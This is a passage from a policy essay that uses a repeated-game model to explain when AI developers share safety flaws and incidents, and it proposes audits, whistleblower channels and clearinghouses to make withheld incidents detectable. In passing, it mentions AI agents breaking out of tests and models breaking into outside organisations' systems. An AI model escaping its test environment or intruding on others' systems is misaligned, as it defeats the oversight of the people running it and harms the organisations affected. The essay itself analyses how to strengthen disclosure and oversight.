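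That is a demanding standard for a young industry, and the study assesses documents, so a company could do more in practice than it has written down. But the study also calculates that a developer would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best practice found at any of the twelve on each criterion. The companies could therefore improve a lot by copying one another.

The wording of the frameworks matters more for sharing than the scores do. Most developers use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, and some commitments became weaker in later versions without clear justification. If a developer promised to warn its rivals "as appropriate" and they discovered that it had not, they could hardly accuse it of breaking the promise.

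### A simple model of the incentive to share

A small model helps explain why sharing works in some cases and fails in others. Suppose six developers each find one safety flaw per round, which might be a month or a quarter. A developer that shares a flaw loses 3 points through staff time, legal risk and lost advantage, and each of the other five gains 2 points from the warning.

If all six developers share, each receives five warnings worth 10 in total and loses 3 by sharing its own flaw, for a net gain of 7 per round. If nobody shares, everyone gets 0. But if one developer withholds its flaw in a round while the others share, it still receives their warnings and avoids the loss of 3, so it gets 10. If the developers met only once, each would do best to withhold its flaw, whatever the others did.

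This can change when developers face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose the others have a chance *q* of catching a developer that withholds in a given round, and permanently cut it off if they do. Each developer values a gain next round at a fraction *d* of the same gain now, so a *d* of 0.9 means the later gain is worth 90% as much.

A developer that withholds once saves 3 today. If the others catch it, it loses 7 in every later round, and that loss is worth

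7*d* + 7*d*² + 7*d*³ + … = 7*d* / (1 − *d*)

today. Sharing pays if the saving is no larger than the expected loss:

3 ≤ *q* × 7*d* / (1 − *d*)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − *d*) gives 3 − 3*d* ≤ 7*qd*, which rearranges to

*d* ≥ 3 / (3 + 7*q*)

A developer that plans to withhold in every round faces the same threshold. It would collect 10 per round until the others caught it, for a total of 10 / (1 − *d*(1 − *q*)), while sharing honestly would bring in 7 / (1 − *d*). The threshold follows from requiring the total from sharing to be at least as high as the total from withholding.

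The table shows how quickly the threshold rises as detection gets worse. The last column gives the fine that would make a developer share even if it cared nothing about the future. That fine is 3 / *q*, because the expected fine has to be at least 3.

| Chance of being caught each round (*q*) | Lowest *d* at which sharing pays | Fine needed if the developer ignores the future |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 3 |
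| 0.5 | 0.46 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 30 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 300 |
| 0 | Never | No fine is enough |

In the model, a safe harbour and a mandate have different effects. A safe harbour lowers the cost of sharing. If it cut the cost from 3 to 2, the threshold at *q* = 0.1 would fall from 0.81 to 0.71, and some hesitant developers would start to share. But as long as sharing has any cost and nobody can detect silence, a developer still does better by withholding.

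A mandate adds a penalty, but that also depends on detection. For example, a company with a one-in-ten chance of being caught faces an expected fine of $100,000 under California's $1 million maximum. That won't deter the company if it expects to save more by staying silent.

In the model, a patient developer with a *d* of 0.9 will share routine flaws even if the chance of being caught, *q*, is only 5%. If *q* is 10%, the developer expects to lose 6.3 by withholding a flaw. It would therefore share an ordinary flaw if revealing it meant a loss of 3, but hide an embarrassing accident if revealing it meant a loss of 10. A voluntary network could therefore appear active while its members withheld the most serious incidents.

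### What the model assumes

The numbers 3 and 2 are invented, and several of the assumptions are generous to sharing:

- **Equal developers.** A leading developer may find more flaws than it learns about from others. It then pays more and gains less, so it needs more patience or a higher chance of detection.
- **A credible punishment.** Cutting off a developer also costs the others its future warnings, worth 2 per round to each of them. They may prefer to forgive it. Its users would also be less safe, and an excluded company might sue under antitrust law.
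- **A real loss from exclusion.** If the others publish their most important warnings anyway, the excluded developer still receives much of the benefit.
- **No honest silence.** Every developer finds a flaw each round, so silence always means withholding. In reality, a developer may have found nothing.
- **A steady future.** A developer that expects to pull far ahead, or to run out of money, has less reason to care about later rounds.

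The model also leaves out reasons to share that are unrelated to punishment. Anthropic published its models' break-ins even though two of the affected organisations hadn't noticed them, and OpenAI told Services Australia about the Medicare breach without a clear duty to do so. Conscience, reputation and fear of a later leak may all have influenced them. But these examples can't show how often companies disclose, because incidents that companies successfully hid don't appear in the public record.

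### Missing data leaves a trace, but a hidden incident does not

Under the Travel Rule, the company receiving a payment can tell when the sender's data is missing, which is an advantage here that has little to do with the size of the rule's penalties. When Mina's 2 ETH arrive at exchange B without a message, B can see the coins and knows that it has no data about the sender. B also has its own legal reasons to ask questions.

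B can't be sure an exchange owed it a message, because the coins might have come from a private wallet. But B knows which payment to investigate, so *q* is fairly high whenever B checks.

If an AI agent breaks out of a test at developer A, developer B receives nothing, so it has no gap in its records and no reason to ask. An outside victim may notice, as Hugging Face did, but may not know which company's agent was responsible. If the accident stays inside A's systems, there is no outside victim. For B, *q* is then close to zero, at the bottom of the table.

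Flaws in public models fall in between. B's researchers can test A's model and may find that a jailbreak that worked last month no longer does. This suggests that A fixed the problem without telling anyone, although a general update could have had the same effect by chance. Distillation campaigns leave traces at several companies. Voluntary sharing should therefore work best for outside attackers, less well for jailbreaks and worst for internal accidents.

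Section 314(b) supports this reasoning, since a suspicious payment usually leaves records at both banks. Participants in Automated Indicator Sharing have no such overlapping records, so when one stops contributing, the others can't tell whether it has seen no attacks or has chosen not to report them.

### How to make silence easier to detect

Audits are the most direct method. An auditor could compare a developer's internal incident log with the warnings it has sent. Checking a random fifth of the entries each round would give the auditor a 20% chance of finding any one withheld incident, and about a 67% chance of finding at least one if the developer had hidden five. In the model, raising *q* from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the threshold from 0.81 to 0.68.

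This works only if the incident is in the log. Staff who expect an audit might describe a break-in as a routine test failure, or never write it down, so an auditor would also need samples of the raw records of what the company's agents did. Even honest companies miss incidents in those records, as Anthropic did when it overlooked the transcripts of its fourth case. The auditor would also need permission to tell someone what it found. Developers' contracts with safety auditors could grant that permission, but a company is unlikely to offer it unless its competitors accept the same terms.

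Whistleblowers can reveal incidents that are missing from the log. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report a serious danger to the state's attorney general or a federal authority, and requires large developers to have an anonymous internal channel. But the protection covers only reports to officials and within the company, so an employee who warned a friend at a rival developer could still lose their job for breaking a confidentiality agreement. A sharing network could narrow this gap by appointing an independent person to receive complaints about withheld warnings, if its members agreed not to punish staff who complained to that person.

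Outside researchers and victims could help too. If a researcher sends a jailbreak to a clearinghouse as well as to the developer, the clearinghouse has a dated record that the developer knew about it. The victim of a break-in could ask every member about the traces it left. A false "no" from the responsible developer would be riskier than silence, because later evidence could expose the lie.

Each of these methods makes detection more likely but also makes the network more burdensome. Auditors would see unreleased models, and complaints could be wrong or malicious. A developer might also come under suspicion for reporting nothing in a quarter when it had no incidents to report. The network would need to let an accused member respond before the others cut it off, or careful developers would have a reason to stay out.
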